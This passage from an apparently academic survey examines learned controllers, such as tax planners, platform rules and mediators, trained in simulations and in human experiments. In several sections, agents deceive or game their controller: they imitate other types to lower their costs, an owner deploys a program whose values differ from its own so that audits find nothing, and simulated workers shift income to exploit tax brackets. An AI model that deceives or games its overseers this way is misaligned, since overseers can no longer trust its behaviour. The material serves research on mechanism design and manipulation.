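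In one version of the model, a controller and an agent share a task whose size only the agent knows. The agent's cost is the square of the amount left undone plus the square of its own contribution. The controller's cost is the agent's cost plus twice the square of the controller's contribution. The controller contributes a fifth of what it believes the size is. If the size is 1 and the controller's belief is correct, the controller contributes 0.2 and the agent 0.4. The agent's cost is then 0.32 and the controller's is 0.40.

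The agent wants the controller to overestimate the size of its task. To pass for an agent with a task of size 1.15, it has to contribute 0.46, and the controller then contributes 0.23. The agent's cost falls to about 0.308, while the controller's rises to about 0.414. Passing for an agent with a task of size 1.5 would instead require a contribution of 0.6 and raise the agent's cost to 0.37. A small exaggeration lowers the agent's cost because the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, while the cost of keeping it up grows with its square.

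Güçlü and colleagues use this kind of imitation to prove a limit on what any controller can achieve. If a controller learns accurately enough to tell similar types apart, each type has something to gain by imitating a neighbour. They give the agent a budget $C_T$, which limits the expected total of its squared departures from its immediate best response over $T$ rounds, multiplied by a constant. The controller's learning regret, here its extra cost compared with knowing the agent's type, is then at best of order

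$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

A simple learning rule achieves this rate if the agent comes close enough to minimising its own costs. When the budget is smaller than $\log T$, manipulation does not change the rate at which regret grows, because learning from noisy data already causes regret of order $\log T$. Beyond that point, regret grows in proportion to the budget. If the budget grows as fast as the number of rounds, the controller keeps losing a fixed amount every round. Passing for 1.15 in the example uses about 0.011 of the budget each round, so a total budget of 10 would last about 890 rounds.

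The controller usually cannot choose the budget, which depends on how much loss an agent can tolerate while misleading the controller. The result also covers only one family of games with squared costs, and it leaves out constant factors that could matter in practice.

More manipulation can help the controller. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the controller's learning rule is biased and the agent's attempts to shift the estimate partly correct the bias. As the budget rises, the controller's regret first falls, then rises again once the agent pushes the estimate too far. Similarly, in the shared task, a controller that tended to underestimate the size could benefit from an agent that exaggerated it slightly. An operator who sees performance improve therefore cannot conclude that the agents have become more honest.

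### Choosing which agent to send

An agent's owner can manipulate a controller without the agent ever acting against its own goals. In the fee example, the owner could build a program that actually values staying out at 0.99 and send it to deal with the controller. The program responds honestly given its own payoffs and has no learning regret when measured by them. It behaves the same way as the deceptive agent in the theorem of Birmpas and colleagues, so the owner can get the same outcomes. An auditor who inspected only the program would find nothing wrong, because the deception lies in the difference between the program's goals and the owner's.

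A truthful auction rule removes this incentive, because sending a program with different values amounts to misreporting. This holds only if the owner receives the goods and pays the bills, and the protection again covers only a single use of a fixed rule.

When both sides choose which program to use, each would like the other's program to adapt. Suppose the seller can use either a program that learns which of the two prices sells or one that always charges 8. The buyer can use either a program that learns which prices are worth accepting or one that never pays more than 4. The table gives the buyer's daily gain, then the seller's, once any learning is over.

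| | Seller's program learns | Seller's program always charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's program learns | depends on how each learns | 2, 8 |
| Buyer's program never pays more than 4 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If one side sends a fixed program, the other does best to send a learner, but if both send fixed programs, they never trade. Chen and colleagues mention work by Kolumbus and Nisan on equilibria in which several players try to manipulate at once. In this example, the order of the choices decides the outcome. A seller earns 8 a day if it can show, before the buyer chooses a program, that its price will stay at 8, but a seller who announces that the price will follow demand gives the buyer a reason to send the program that never pays more than 4.

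## Simulations: controllers trained and tested on artificial populations

The theorems so far apply to games whose structure someone can write down. Nobody can usefully do this for an economy in which workers gather materials, trade them and build houses, so we can't calculate how the workers will respond to a new tax. A developer can instead fill a simulated economy with learning programs, set a tax and watch what they do. A controller trained in this simulation can try millions of taxes before anyone uses it to tax real people.

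### Two learners, each changing the other's problem

The best-known controller of this kind is the AI Economist, built at the software company Salesforce. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to set income taxes for simulated workers who were still learning how to earn a living. At first, the planner and the workers act almost at random. Workers spend effort wandering, earn little and lose much of it to random taxes, so they learn that working is not worth the effort. If they stop working altogether, every tax raises nothing, and the planner cannot learn which taxes are better.

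The problem persists after both sides become competent, because each change in the tax changes the workers' best behaviour, which in turn changes the best tax. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, reports that the planner's score swung widely early in training, even with measures to stabilise it. If the planner began optimising too soon, it failed to improve, partly because the workers' poor play distorted what it learned about each tax.

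One remedy is a curriculum, which starts with an easy problem and gradually makes it harder. In the 2020 version, the workers first trained without taxes. The planner then joined them, with a cap on tax rates that rose from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million of 400 million training steps. The 2022 version phased in the cost of labour first and taxes afterwards. It also made the planner set highly random rates until it began to optimise at about 30 million steps, so that the workers first experienced many different tax schedules. When workers can already respond sensibly to many taxes, the planner can measure the effects of each one more accurately.

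In the 2020 version of the AI Economist, the workers and the planner updated their networks in the same episodes, so the workers never finished adapting to one tax policy before the planner changed it. The nesting is therefore looser than Garrido-Merchán's description of the system as nested reinforcement learning suggests.

Another remedy is for the controller to calculate how its incentives will change what the agents learn. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so with a bonus $b$, cooperating is worth $b-1$ more than defecting. Suppose a player cooperates with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises its average payoff, with step size $\eta$. Then

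$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,(b-1)\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\theta_{\text{new}}}{db} = \eta\,p(1-p).$$

The controller can use this derivative to calculate how changing the bonus affects its own objective, a technique called meta-gradients. This works before the players have finished learning, but it requires knowledge of how they learn. Timing matters because the derivative depends on how often the player already cooperates. It is about $0.19\eta$ when the player cooperates a quarter of the time, but only about $0.01\eta$ when the player cooperates 1% of the time. In the second case, a slightly larger bonus hardly changes the player's next step, so the controller gets little information about how to adjust the bonus. Baumann and colleagues' planner used this approach, looking one learning step ahead.

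A third method, the Stackelberg POMDP, treats the agents' learning as part of the controller's environment. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a learner that sees only part of its situation. Each episode has two phases. In the first, the agents learn under the controller's rule, and the controller receives no reward. In the second, the agents stop learning and the controller is rewarded for what they now do, so it gains nothing from a rule that looks good only while they are still learning.

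Most of the training time is spent waiting for the agents to adapt. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, gave the agents 50,000 steps to adapt for every 30 steps that were scored. Training lasted 50 million steps, so the controller got only about 1,000 scored trials.

### The economy of the AI Economist

Four workers live on a grid with patches of wood and stone. A worker with one unit of each can build a house to earn coins or sell the materials to the others. Workers differ in skill. In the 2020 version, the least skilled earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Every action takes effort, which workers dislike. They want coins, but each extra coin is worth a little less to them than the one before.

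The workers specialised without being assigned occupations. In a typical episode without taxes, the two least skilled only gathered materials and sold them, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. The fourth built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The bracket boundaries follow the 2018 United States federal brackets, with one coin equal to 1,000 dollars. At the end of the period, each worker pays tax and gets back an equal share of the revenue. The planner sees what the workers own but not their skills, and it must apply the same schedule to everyone. In the 2022 version, the planner chose rates in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules per period.

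The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins earned. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. For $N$ workers,

$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini},$$

where the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. If one of two workers has 100 coins and the other 300, equality is 0.5 and the score is 200. If both have 101, the score is 202. This objective therefore favours the second outcome, although it contains only about half as many coins and leaves the poorer worker just one coin better off.

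Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, the federal rates of 2018, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001 for the optimal tax rate on an extra coin of income at level $z$:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e(z)}.$$

$G$ is the weight that society gives to an extra coin for people above this income, compared with an average of 1. $\alpha$ measures how much income lies at this level relative to the number of people above it. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of an extra coin rises by 1%. With $G = 0.4$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $e = 0.87$, the formula gives a rate of 31%. Raising $e$ to 3 lowers the rate to 12%, because people who respond strongly would work much less under a high rate.

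In the 2020 experiment, the learned planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, the best baseline. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

Part of the gain came through trade. Under the learned taxes, the most skilled worker bought more materials from the gatherers, so more of her income reached them than under the Saez formula, when she gathered more herself. In the 2022 version, when the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the two poorest workers also earned less because their best customer bought less wood and stone, although neither worker's income came near that bracket.

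### Workers who moved their income

The workers also learned to cut their taxes by alternating between periods of high and low income instead of earning a steady amount. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a period's income and 20% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 in each of two periods pays 100 in total. If she earns nothing in the first period and 200 in the second, she pays only 70. With the two rates swapped, she pays 40 on steady earnings and 70 on uneven earnings, so alternating no longer lowers her taxes.

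In their simulation, Zheng and colleagues found this behaviour, which they call tax gaming, under both the Saez formula and the learned planner. Both set lower rates on some high incomes than on some lower ones. The researchers did not find it under the federal schedule, where rates only rise with income. The workers were not evading tax, since they could not hide income.

Nobody had programmed the workers to look for this tactic, and a one-period theory could not have revealed it. It also affects the comparison between the two tax schemes. The planner trained alongside workers who moved their income, so its rates already reflected the loss, whereas the Saez formula assumes a single period, with no other period to move income to. According to Zheng and colleagues, the learned planner lost more revenue as tax gaming increased but still raised the most overall.

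With this tactic, the workers exploited the current schedule and did not need to influence later ones, unlike the buyer who refused a price of 8 to make a seller lower it. They also had no reason to influence the planner's training, since each worker maximised her own rewards within one episode of ten periods. Giving up income to shift the planner's next update would only have lowered her score.

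### What a 16% gain proves

One test of the training method used a simpler economy, in which 100 workers each choose once how much to work and their choices do not affect one another. The Saez formula gives the optimal tax there, and the trained planner arrived at nearly the same schedule and the same welfare. The planner's advantage in the larger economy, where the formula's assumptions fail, is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the training method.

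The size of the advantage is less certain, because the 2020 comparison gave the formula and the planner different goals. The formula weighted each worker in inverse proportion to income. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it did not directly maximise the planner's goal, equality times productivity, although its schedule tended to improve that score.

The formula also needs an elasticity, and the usual way of estimating it failed in this economy. A regression of incomes on tax rates gave about 0.87, but the formula performed best with around 3. Zheng and colleagues trace much of the gap to trade between the workers, which the formula ignores. In 2022 they gave the formula whichever elasticity produced the highest score. The planner's lead was then 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. On a second objective, an average of the workers' utilities weighted towards the poor, the lead was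 8% and 2% respectively. The two versions of the simulation differ in other ways, so the change in elasticity may not account for all of the drop from 16%.

The population was also less varied than four or ten separate learners would be, because all workers shared one neural network and differed only in what they saw, including their skills and positions. If one worker discovered a useful trick, the others acquired it at once, whereas real taxpayers learn at different speeds and many never find the trick.

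### Training for the worst response

A rule can look good in a simulation because the agents happened to settle on the better of two equilibria. In the stag hunt, a controller that does nothing appears to succeed if the simulated hunters begin by hunting stag. With other starting habits, both would end up hunting hare under the same controller.

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, first circulated in 2021, train the controller against the worst response it could reasonably face. Write $x_0$ for the controller's policy, $u_0$ for its payoff and $X(x_0)$ for the set of plausible responses. Training then aims at

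$$\max_{x_0}\ \min_{x\in X(x_0)} u_0(x_0,x).$$

The plausible responses are the coarse correlated equilibria, patterns of joint play in which no agent would do better on average by switching to one fixed action. The average play of no-regret learners ends up in this set. Zhao and colleagues widen the set to include patterns in which an agent could gain up to $\varepsilon$ on average from such a switch. This covers taxpayers who optimise imperfectly or whose aims differ slightly from those in the simulation.

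The argument extends to far-sighted agents but gives little protection there. For an agent that values each round at 90% of the one before, the formula sets the allowance at ten times the largest payoff. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no agent can fall short by more than 1, so every possible behaviour falls within the allowance and the controller can guarantee only its maximin payoff.

Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that it becomes easier in "smooth" games, the class to which Roughgarden's bound on selfish traffic belongs. In road networks where delays grow linearly with traffic, an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium that does at least 40% of the worst possible harm, apart from a small error. The algorithm is too slow for a simulated economy, so in practice they give each agent a mixed reward,

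$$\frac{\lambda_i u_i - u_0}{1+\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's own payoff. With $\lambda_i = 3$, three-quarters of the agent's motive is self-interest and a quarter is harming the controller. The idea is to adjust $\lambda_i$ until the agent does as much harm as it can without sacrificing more than the allowance.

They tested this in the AI Economist's simulated economy, with taxpayers unlike those in training. Some were more or less averse to risk, which in this model also determines how quickly the value of extra coins falls as they accumulate more. Others behaved more randomly. The table shows equality multiplied by productivity.

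| Taxpayers in the test | No taxes | US federal | Saez | AI Economist | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training (risk aversion 0.23) | 326 | 335 | 381 | 386 | 375 |
| Risk aversion 0.11 | 527 | 637 | 597 | 628 | 646 |
| Risk aversion 0.19 | 427 | 497 | 487 | 515 | 514 |
| Risk aversion 0.27 | 162 | 150 | 189 | 123 | 164 |
| More random | 248 | 270 | 265 | 267 | 266 |
| Much more random | 112 | 121 | 127 | 129 | 131 |

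Zhao and colleagues report that robust training raises welfare by up to 15%. That figure matches the first row if the baseline is no taxes, where welfare is 326, compared with 375 under the robust planner. The robust planner's welfare is slightly lower than the Saez formula's in that row, 8% higher when risk aversion is 0.11, and 13% lower when it is 0.27.

The original AI Economist does worst in the fourth row. When risk aversion rises from 0.23 to 0.27, its taxes go from the best of the five schemes to 24% below having no taxes. Retraining on taxpayers with a risk aversion of 0.27 did not solve the problem, as the new planner scored only 137 with them, still below the score without taxes. This suggests that the training itself went wrong, as well as the transfer to a new population.

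Robust training repaired most of this damage, but Zhao and colleagues overstate the result when they describe their planner as statistically tied with the best policy on every type of taxpayer. Its 164 in the fourth row is well below the formula's 189, and the reported margins of error are too small to explain the difference. It is also unclear how much the adversarial training contributed. Larger allowances are supposed to produce more hostile agents, but the reported planner used an allowance of −30, which is a stricter condition than equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues note that a small enough allowance prevents the agents from being hostile.

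The first row also shows that the AI Economist's lead over the Saez formula is just over 1% in this run of the economy, compared with 16% and 12% in the earlier papers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a controller against deliberately hostile agents, in an abstract game of random payoffs rather than in the economy. A controller trained in the ordinary way averaged 104 with the agents it expected and −232 with agents that gave as much weight to harming it as to their own payoffs. Robust training with a large allowance raised these averages to 221 and −53. Training directly against the hostile agents produced a similar result against them, −47, but only 131 with the expected agents. All these figures come from the better half of twenty training runs and vary a good deal between runs.

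### Rules against colluding sellers

Independent pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, as in an earlier example. An online shop has some power to prevent this because it decides which offers to feature on a product's page. Brero and colleagues trained a controller to make that decision in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller has a production cost of 1 and chooses among five prices from 0.95 to 2.1. The sellers use Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the last round.

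The controller's aim is consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. In this model, it is about 0.94 when buyers can choose between the two sellers and both charge 1.24, the lowest of the five prices that covers costs. It falls to about 0.41 if both charge 1.81.

Economists had already designed two rules for such markets by hand. One features only the cheaper seller, and the other also takes past prices into account. Both raised consumer surplus in the simulation, but they leave buyers with a single product, and buyers differ in which product suits them. Even at the lowest possible price, 1.24, surplus with one seller is only about 0.77, almost a fifth less than is attainable.

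The learned controller sets a price threshold and features every seller whose price is at or below it. By the end of training, both sellers charged the lowest price that covered their cost, the controller featured both, and surplus was close to 0.94. Splitting each episode into a learning phase and a scored phase was essential. When Brero and colleagues instead rewarded the controller at every step while the sellers were still learning, it did no better than the stronger of the two hand-designed rules.

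Brero and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold just above the sellers' cost has only one equilibrium, in which all sellers price at or below the threshold and buyers get almost the greatest possible surplus. Anyone who knew the cost could therefore have set a good threshold without training. A real platform usually doesn't know the cost, and the learned controller worked without it. The controller did about as well when it could observe only the sellers' prices as when it could also read their internal estimates during training.

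Brero and colleagues tested the trained rules on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. A fixed threshold learned for a cost of 1 excluded every seller, so surplus was zero. A threshold that depended on current prices did much better if training had included random prices. Sellers quoted these 40% of the time during the scored phase, which taught the controller to allow higher prices in some cases. This controller still limited collusion considerably when the cost was 1.

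Allowing high prices from high-cost sellers gives low-cost sellers a reason to pass for high-cost ones, much as the type A poacher passed for type B. The Q-learners did not exploit this enough to undo the rule. But they restarted learning whenever the platform changed its rule, so they could not hold out for a better rule later. They were also still choosing random prices about 60% of the time when the learning phase ended, and the researchers turned this off for scoring. A company that has sold through the same platform for years would be a harder test.

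### Mediators that agents can decline

The sellers could not opt out of the platform's rule. A mediator is a controller that acts only for agents who ask it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can cooperate for both players if both join, and defect for a player who joins alone. If the other player joins, joining yields 3 and staying out yields at most 1. If the other player stays out, the mediator defects, which is what a player acting independently should do anyway. Joining is therefore never worse than staying out, and both players cooperate without any payments, whereas the bonus of 1.1 cost the controller 2.2 every round.

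Unlike this simple rule, a mediator trained to maximise the group's total payoff may sacrifice one agent for the benefit of the rest, and that agent will then decline to join. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) therefore trains the mediator to maximise total welfare subject to constraints that encourage agents to join. The option to leave limits the harm a badly trained mediator can do to any one agent, a protection that taxpayers in the AI Economist don't have.

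### Networks and populations of language models

Later planners govern populations in which each member deals only with neighbours. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, every individual has a resource pool shared with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and each neighbour's. The pools grow, and the planner decides how to divide each one. Cooperating requires a minimum stock of resources, which rises with the number of neighbours. Someone with three neighbours contributes to four pools and needs at least 4 units. The paper describes anyone below the minimum as being in a poverty trap.

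If every pool in this game is split equally, defectors get the same share as cooperators while contributing nothing, and cooperation falls to almost zero. Making shares proportional to contributions rewards cooperation, but anyone who drops below the minimum cannot contribute, so they receive nothing and cannot recover. Cooperation then stays at about 0.5, and the Gini index reaches about 0.65. The planner, trained with a neural network that takes the players' connections as input, raised cooperation to nearly 1 with a Gini index of about 0.3. These results come from 200-step trials on networks with a few highly connected members.

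The limit on each pool grows with the square of the number of cooperators, so getting everyone to cooperate at once brings a large reward. In a group of four, the limit is four times as high when all four cooperate as when two do. This rule helps a planner that can rescue people from the poverty trap, and a different growth rule might give it a smaller advantage.

The individuals do not plan, either. They follow the Fermi rule, a standard formula from evolutionary game theory in which people tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. They therefore can't anticipate the planner's response or pretend to be poor to get a larger share. The paper reports that a simpler rule distilled from the planner remained effective on other kinds of network and with other parameters, but these tests did not include strategic individuals.

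The planner that places facilities for residents with different tastes handles variety among agents more directly. It infers hidden traits from each resident's past behaviour and uses them to predict how that resident will respond to a new arrangement. It can then train partly on these predictions, so it needs fewer trials with the population itself. A resident that understood this would have the same incentive as a follower to act as though its tastes were different.

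Other simulations replace reinforcement learners with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to income tax with up to 100 workers, each a language model playing a person with characteristics based on United States census data. The planner, also a language model, proposes tax schedules and revises them based on the results, while its weights stay fixed. Karten and colleagues report higher welfare than under the Saez formula. The census data make the mix of incomes and occupations more realistic, but they don't show that a model told to act as a 45-year-old electrician will change its hours as an electrician would when taxes change.

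In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a manager decides only who can see whose past actions, and pays nobody. Ten language-model agents play 20 rounds. By default, each sees its own history and one anonymous summary of the group's last result. After the first round, the manager adds a limited number of observation links, which then stay fixed. All ten agents are copies of one model with the same prompt and differ only in the information they receive. This makes it possible to attribute differences in behaviour to the links, but leaves open how a mixed group of models would respond.

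### How far a simulated score carries

The strongest argument for simulation is that simulated agents can adapt to a policy nobody has tried. Historical data cannot directly show how people would adapt, because they formed their habits under the old policy and may change them under the new one. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique. Zheng and colleagues present the AI Economist as an answer to it, but the system only partly answers it, because the simulated workers readapt to each tax while the designers still choose what the workers want and what they can do. Zheng and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume rational workers when studying taxes, which involve high stakes and repeated decisions, but they concede that the assumption suits other policies less well.

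The learned taxes also fit their simulated economy closely. Zheng and colleagues found a median distance of 0.15 between tax schedules from training runs in the same setting, and 0.57 between schedules from settings that differed in the map, the number of workers or the objective. The similarity within a setting is reassuring about the method, but the differences between settings are a reason to distrust any single schedule outside the economy that produced it.

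Even the ranking of rules depends on the population. In Zhao and colleagues' table, the AI Economist scores highest in two of the six rows, the robust planner in two, and the Saez formula and the federal schedule in one each. A developer who tested only one kind of taxpayer could have picked any of the four as the best.

A failure in simulation supports a more general conclusion than a success does, because one population in which a rule fails, however artificial, is enough to prove that the rule is not safe for every population. Such failures include the fixed price threshold that excluded every seller and the taxes that did worse than no taxes after a small change in risk aversion. Simulation also allows tests that would be reckless on a real group, as when Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner and cooperation collapsed.

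A good score, by contrast, is the weakest guarantee on the earlier scale, an average over a sampled population. Zheng and colleagues say that they do not endorse their tax schedules for real use. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applies the same framework to pandemic policy, includes a similar warning.

Few of these tests included agents that tried to exploit the controller. The clearest exception is the hostile agents in Zhao and colleagues' abstract game, but even they did not plan across training updates. People can also do things that no simulated agent learned. When Zheng and colleagues had people play a version of the tax game without trading, some trapped rivals in corners or blocked their way to the wood and stone.

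## Laboratory experiments: controllers that govern paid human players

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tested several learned controllers on groups of strangers who play a game online for money. These groups cannot play enough games to train a controller, because training takes millions of games and a session with one group lasts about half an hour.

The researchers first train the controller on simulated players. To build these, they record people playing under a variety of rules, then train neural networks to predict each player's next action from what that player could see, such as everyone's last contributions and payouts. The controller trains on groups of these networks until its score stops improving. The researchers then stop training it and test it on new people, usually comparing it with rules written by hand. They can add the new recordings to the old ones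 and repeat the process.

Zheng and colleagues had to specify goals for the workers in the AI Economist, but a model that imitates human players doesn't require this. It reproduces the players' habits, including those that cost them money.

### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to divide money that four players had earned together. In each of ten rounds, one player, the "head", receives 10 coins. The other three receive equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the controller decides how much of it each player gets.

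Koster and colleagues compared the controller with three rules that correspond to familiar political positions. Suppose the head player has 10 coins and contributes all of them, while the other three players have 4 coins each and contribute 2 each. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Head gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.4 | 6.4 |
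| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 10.24 | 5.12 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards effort rather than wealth, but it gives the head little reason to contribute. If everyone contributes everything, the fund comes to 35.2 coins and each player gets 8.8, which is less than the 10 the head would have had by keeping her coins. In an experiment with 756 people, the poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, while the head's contributions stayed flat. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one.

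The controller's goal was to win votes. Each group played ten rounds under each of two rules, and its members then voted on which rule to use for four more paid rounds. If a rule got three of the four votes, the group had a 75% chance of playing under it. Each vote for a rule therefore raised the chance that it would be used, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

The imitations also had to vote. In pilot games, people's votes depended mainly on how much they had received relative to their own coins, so Koster and colleagues gave the imitations a voting formula based on that ratio. They then trained the controller to win the imitations' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other hand-written rules in simulated elections.

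The table shows the percentage of votes the controller won from real people. The last column compares this controller with a second learned controller, which had trained on simulated players who only maximised their own payoffs.

| Coins of head and others | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against controller trained on payoff-maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
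| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57 | 62 | 44 | 55 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70 | 67 | 52 | 51 |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63 | 58 | 58 | 67 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69 | 58 | 51 | 64 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71 | 60 | 65 | 48 |
| All groups | 66 | 61 | 54 | 57 |

The controller clearly beat the first two rules, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule is much less secure. Koster and colleagues report that it won 54.5% of votes overall (951 of 1,744), but the votes they list by endowment add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%. Most of the lead comes from groups in which everyone had 10 coins. In the other four conditions combined, the controller won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 51%. It lost in the most unequal groups, though Koster and colleagues pool those with the next most unequal groups and report no reliable difference.

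The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but also penalizes free riders. It pays people mainly by the share of their own coins that they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Koster and colleagues could see this in a chart because they gave the controller no memory, so its division depends only on the current round's coins and contributions. Players also rated it as more transparent and predictable than strict equality, even though an equal split is easier to predict.

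When endowments were unequal, the controller trained on payoff-maximisers paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The richest player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost too. Training on simulated payoff-maximisers had evidently not prepared the controller for how quickly a real rich player would stop contributing. When all four players started with the same amount, the two controllers did about equally well, so training on imitations of people mattered only when endowments were unequal.

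This result also bears on the risk, which Koster and colleagues acknowledge, that a controller trained on votes will sacrifice a minority. Here the head had some protection because the others needed her money, but a minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection.

In a final test, 61 people who had played the game before took the controller's place. They practised on the imitations for up to an hour, then divided the fund for new groups whose members had 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, earning £2 for each vote they won. The learned controller got 63% of the votes against them. The human referees responded less than the controller to what players contributed, and paid too little to poorer players who gave generously. These referees had practised on only three full games and one half-length game, compared with about five million for the controller, so the result shows little about how well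 an experienced person could do.

### Other ways to train on the same game

Two further projects changed the training method. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) used two-level training with simulated players instead of imitations. These players started with random habits and, over ten steps, adjusted their contributions in whatever direction raised their own payoffs. The controller's reward was the players' average payoff over all ten steps, so it favored helping them learn quickly as well as reaching high payoffs by the end.

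Balaguer and colleagues then tested this controller on 236 groups of people with unequal endowments. As in the simulation, average payoffs were higher than under the hand-written rules. The human data are poor, however, because a program that played at random replaced anyone who dropped out. The researchers later removed these random moves, which made up 39% of all responses, but the people who stayed had already been reacting to them.

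Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, kept the imitations but removed the earlier project's need for a strong rival rule to train against and a hand-written voting formula. The controller competes for votes with a copy of itself, and a network learns from the data how people vote. The researchers started with a random rule, recorded new groups playing under the current version, updated the imitations and improved the controller. They repeated this process seven times, with 1,656 people in total, for about $40,000.

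The final rule was similar to the first project's, although it took only about a quarter as many recorded games. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the best hand-written one, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first project's controller, trained in a different way, also won about 54% against that rule.

In *HCMD-zero*, each set of imitations predicted people's behaviour less well as the controller moved further from the versions in the training data. For the people recorded in the fourth iteration, imitations from the second iteration had a prediction error 23% higher than imitations trained with the new data, and those from the third had an error 14% higher. Balaguer and colleagues attribute this to people changing their behaviour in response to the new rules. Part of the gap may instead come from the larger network that the researchers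 switched to in the fourth iteration.

### A planner that recommends links

The controllers described so far divide money. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one that can only recommend which players should be connected. Sixteen people play 15 rounds on a network, without knowing the number in advance. In each round, everyone chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1. After each round, the controller recommends links to make or break, and the players can accept or refuse.

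McKee and colleagues trained the planner on simple programs instead of neural networks that imitate people. Each program cooperates with a probability that depends on its own disposition, the number of its neighbours and how many of them cooperated. The researchers fitted the programs to the behaviour of people in games without the planner. In this model, a player's willingness to accept a link depends only on whether the other player cooperated in the previous round. The programs could therefore start cooperating because their neighbours did, but they could not anticipate what the planner would do.

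The study then compared four conditions with human players. On average, groups began with 69.5% of players cooperating. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% when the network never changed (176 people in 11 groups), 57.0% when the recommendations were random, and 61.2% under a hand-written rule that separated defectors from cooperators. With the learned planner, cooperation rose to 77.7% (208 people in 13 groups).

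The planner was more lenient towards defectors than the hand-written rule. It nearly always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking a link between two defectors. Its advice for a cooperator and a defector changed during the game. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four. Over time, the planner also advised more cooperators to drop their links to defectors. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators, while the cooperators formed a densely connected centre.

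McKee and colleagues tested whether this pattern was enough to explain the result. They wrote a simple planner that uses only the round number and the two players' last actions. For instance, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the last round. In 14 new groups, it supported cooperation about as well as the neural network. Cooperation fell under another planner that produced about as many links as the original but ignored who had cooperated. It fell even faster under a planner that connected as many people as possible. The effect may therefore come from how the planner treats defectors, since the number of links does not explain it.

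Under the learned planner, however, defectors still never earned less than cooperators on average. For example, a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, would gain 0.8 and pay 0.5, for a net 0.3, while a defector with only four neighbours, all cooperators, would gain 0.4 and pay nothing. People seem to have cooperated for reasons other than their immediate payoff, and McKee and colleagues suggest fairness and conformity. Unlike the 1.1 bonus in the prisoner's dilemma, this planner relies on motives that people often have. A group of programs built to maximise their own payoffs might respond to the same recommendations by defecting.

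### A shared pool that can run dry

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a problem in which today's generosity can use up tomorrow's budget. A pool starts with 200 units, which is also the most it can hold. Each round, the controller offers part of the pool to four players. Each player keeps some of the offer as profit and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If $R_t$ is the pool after round $t$, $e_{i,t}$ the offer to player $i$ and $c_{i,t}$ the amount that player returns, then

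$$R_t=\min\Big(200,\; R_{t-1}-\sum_i e_{i,t}+1.4\sum_i c_{i,t}\Big).$$

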